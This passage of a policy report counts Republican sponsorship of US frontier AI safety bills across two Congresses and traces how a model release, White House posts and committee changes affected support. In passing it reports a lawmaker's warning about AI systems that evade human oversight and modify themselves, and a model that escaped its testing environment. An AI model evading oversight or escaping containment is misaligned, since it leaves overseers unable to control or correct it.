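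| AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act | A similar bill on reporting AI flaws got through committee | 1, then 1 |
| Thune–Klobuchar act | Thune and Klobuchar negotiated a stricter successor but did not introduce it | 4, then none |
| AI public health strategy bill | Budd and Markey may have reintroduced it | 1, then unconfirmed |
| Romney's review bill | No known successor | 2, then none |
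| AI and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act (two bills) | No known successor | 4, then none |
| Nuclear launch bill | Congress had already enacted a weaker policy statement; no later version with a Republican is known | 1, then none |

The five bills that were clearly reintroduced had 12 Republican signatures in the 118th Congress and 12 in the 119th, although some of the later lists show only who had signed when the bill was introduced. At least six of the later 12 came from Republicans who had also signed the earlier version of the same bill, so up to half may have come from new signers.

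All five bills rely on voluntary cooperation. The two bills from the 118th Congress that would have put duties on AI companies, Romney's and the Thune–Klobuchar act, were not reintroduced. Their six Republican sponsors and cosponsors were Romney, Jerry Moran, Thune, Wicker, Shelley Moore Capito and Cynthia Lummis. None is known to have sponsored or cosponsored a binding bill in the 119th Congress.

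In the 119th Congress, nine Republicans sponsored or cosponsored binding bills, which would impose duties on AI companies: Chuck Grassley, Hawley, Blackburn, Obernolte, Mike Lawler, Nathaniel Moran, Anna Paulina Luna, Scott Franklin and Erin Houchin. None of them had backed such a bill in the previous Congress. Republican sponsorships and cosponsorships rose from six on two binding bills in that Congress to 13 on seven.

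### The new signers

Of the 14 first-time signers, 13 had served in the 118th Congress, including Jim Banks, who was then in the House. Only Jeff Hurd of Colorado entered Congress in January 2025. Most of the growth therefore came from sitting members signing on rather than from elections.

Hawley and Blackburn did not wait for the White House to change its position before supporting the bill. Hawley introduced it in September 2025, when the administration was promoting growth and Cruz was trying to revive the moratorium. Blackburn joined him in March 2026, a month before Anthropic announced Mythos.

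Nathaniel Moran, Franklin and Houchin became involved later and for more varied reasons. Moran introduced his incident reporting bill on June 25, 2026. His office's launch statement, *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, warned of AI systems that modify their own behavior, evade human oversight and speed up their own development. Republicans' launch statements rarely put loss of control so near the center of the argument. Four weeks later, Moran also cosponsored the AI Kill Switch Act.

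Franklin and Houchin both became involved through Obernolte's draft. Franklin also signed Obernolte's testing center bill, so he has signed only bills that Obernolte sponsored. Nobody yet knows whether he would keep signing such bills if Obernolte stopped leading them. Houchin has signed only the FRONTIER Act, but her comments on a model that escaped its testing environment suggest she has her own reason for supporting it.

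### Before and after Mythos

For more than a year, the administration's main interest in AI safety legislation was overriding state laws. That changed after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. Bullock described an executive order for a voluntary program, led by the National Security Agency, to test how well new models could carry out cyberattacks. Senior officials also considered mandatory licensing before release, modeled on the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines. On June 12, the government imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5.

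Republican signatures in the 119th Congress changed at about the same time.

| | January 2025 to March 2026 | April to early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures in the Senate | 12 | 1 |
| Signatures in the House | 4 | 13 |
| First-time signers | 5 | 9 |
| Signatures on binding bills | 7 | 6 |

House Republicans signed onto bills three times as often in about half the time. A friendlier White House may have made signing politically safer, and some members may have concluded from Mythos that the danger was real. These explanations are hard to separate because Mythos influenced both the White House and Congress.

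Ordinary scheduling explains some of the increase too. Five of the 13 House signatures are on two bills that the Science Committee took up in June, and the committee had approved similar bills in 2024. Obernolte had also begun looking for a Democratic partner before Mythos.

The Senate record is a reason not to overstate the White House's influence on Republican support. Senate Republicans signed counted bills 12 times while the administration was hostile or indifferent, and only Banks signed one after April. Thune and Cruz were negotiating by then, which may have given other Republicans a reason to wait. Katie Britt and James Lankford joined a transparency bill in September, but it is unclear whether that bill covers model safety.

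### The "hoax" post and what followed

In his "hoax" post of September 14, 2026, Trump asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them (Solender). In another post that day, he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies (Roll Call).

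Luna cosponsored the AI Kill Switch Act the day after the president attacked the idea behind it. This is the only known case of a Republican signing on to a bill counted in this report just after such an attack. She may not have meant it as defiance, since she could have agreed days earlier, but she evidently did not ask Ted Lieu, the bill's sponsor, to hold back the form that added her name.

No Republican is known to have withdrawn from a frontier bill after the post. No others are known to have joined one, but this is weak evidence that Trump deterred them. No Republican is known to have joined the AI Kill Switch Act or the FRONTIER Act in the seven weeks before the post either, when the administration was still showing more concern about AI.

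Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana planned to ask the Senate on September 16 to pass a kill switch bill by unanimous consent. Companies would have controlled the switch, which let Kennedy respond to public alarm without giving officials the power that Lieu's bill would create. He told Everett and Gold that a broader AI bill would be impossible before the midterms and probably in the lame duck session as well.

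Johnson went furthest in defending the industry. The day after Trump's post, he said that the companies could regulate themselves and "don't need the government to tell them to slow it down" (Roll Call). He also said a moratorium on AI development would make the United States lose its lead over China. But neither the FRONTIER Act nor the AI Kill Switch Act called for a moratorium. His argument applied more to Bernie Sanders's plan to pause AI development than to these bills, which members of his own party had signed on to.

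Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who had cast the only vote to keep the moratorium on state laws, rejected the word "hoax". He wanted the industry to start a kind of Manhattan Project on regulating itself and to work out how to punish companies that broke the rules. Congress could then write some of those rules into law. He was retiring and had little to fear from Trump, so his preference for letting the companies go first seems to have been a matter of principle.

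Hawley, by contrast, was glad that the administration was informally testing some models, but he wanted a law to make sure the tests continued. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that the White House described its testing framework to a handful of companies in August without publishing it, and that more than two dozen advocates from the left and right asked to see it. Hawley had the better argument on this point, because an informal program can end whenever a president changes his mind, and Trump's tone had changed twice in six months.

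Hawley also used the power to investigate, which did not depend on his leaders. He told OpenAI that a Senate subcommittee planned to investigate its role in the Hugging Face attack, sent the company 16 questions and called its conduct "reckless". A count of signatures does not include investigations, although they may put more pressure on a company than a stalled bill does.

In early November, Reuters reported that Trump said he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the country far behind China. On November 19, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed any form of robust regulation. Celeste Maloy endorsed the outline of the SAFE AI Act the same day. However, no Republican is known to have signed on to a numbered frontier bill since Trump's tone softened, when Congress had little time left to pass one.

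### Research on how AI became a partisan issue

*How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, examines how early AI policy in the states avoided party conflict and why that might not last. It draws on a survey of 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022, and on debates over four AI measures enacted in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois between 2019 and 2022.

The researchers identified four things that can make a new issue partisan: how people define the problem, which policy tools they propose, who takes part, and which existing policy field the issue is placed in. A bill on AI in hiring, for instance, could be treated as a matter of business efficiency or of racial discrimination. Legislators who want to avoid partisan conflict can place it in the less contentious field, a tactic the researchers call "subsystem shopping". They found that cooperation grew harder as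 AI became part of fields that one party already dominated, as lobbying became better organized, and as mild proposals gave way to stronger ones.

Hawley's record in Congress fits the point about fields of policy, since his bill on chatbots and children passed the Judiciary Committee unanimously while his testing bill stalled in Commerce. The point about who takes part also fits, though unexpectedly. In September 2026, OpenAI was lobbying for mandatory national safety requirements, according to LaCasse. Trump treated the industry's request as evidence that something was wrong, although a company's support might normally reassure Republicans who worry about burdens on business.

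The prediction about stronger tools has less support. Republicans signed on to binding bills more often in the 119th Congress than in the 118th, even as the proposed powers grew. But the count includes only bills with at least one Republican, so it would miss polarization in which Democrats wrote strict bills alone, such as Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. Nine Democrats and no Republicans joined the AI Kill Switch Act in October, which is another sign of a widening gap between the parties.

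The study of state legislators is a limited guide to Congress. Only about 2 percent of the legislators contacted took part, and the survey predates ChatGPT. The laws in the case studies dealt with particular uses of AI rather than catastrophic risk, and the state legislators did not have a president posting about their bills.

### What expires in January 2027

All 17 of the 119th Congress's frontier bills with a named Republican, which together carry at least 30 Republican signatures, will lapse on January 3, 2027, unless they become law first. Committee approval lapses too, so Obernolte's proposed testing center, which has won committee approval in two Congresses, would have to start again in a third. By early December, Cruz was not known to have held the lame-duck markup he had suggested.

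In January, Republican chairmen, including Cruz at Commerce and Brian Babin at Science, will lose their committees to Democrats. Several bills have advanced with a chairman's backing, which only Democrats will then be able to give. Lieu and Bill Foster are pushing for a select committee on AI with subpoena power. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, was reportedly open to it, although Democrats on the existing committees may not want to give up their authority (LaCasse).

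Thune will lose his Democratic partner as well as his majority. Klobuchar, who worked with him on both of his AI bills, will leave the Senate because Minnesota elected her governor in November. She also cosponsored Grassley's whistleblower bill. A Republican's support for a joint bill can end because the Democrat leaves, and nobody counts that as a loss of Republican support.

Republican senators may be no less likely to sign frontier bills when their party is in the minority. At least 11 of the 49 Republican senators signed one in the 118th Congress, when Democrats ran the Senate, compared with seven of 53 after Republicans took over. One reason may be that Democratic chairmen had bills to offer and wanted Republicans to sign them. The sponsor of the Future of AI Innovation Act changed from a Democrat to a Republican when the Senate majority changed, so the bill could easily have a Democratic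 sponsor again if Democrats regained the majority.

Republican sponsors will matter more than before. With 54 senators, Democrats would need six Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. Trump has also promised to veto Democratic legislation, according to MPR News. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 13 Republican senators and about 35 House Republicans. In the 119th Congress, seven Republican senators and 12 House Republicans signed any frontier bill.
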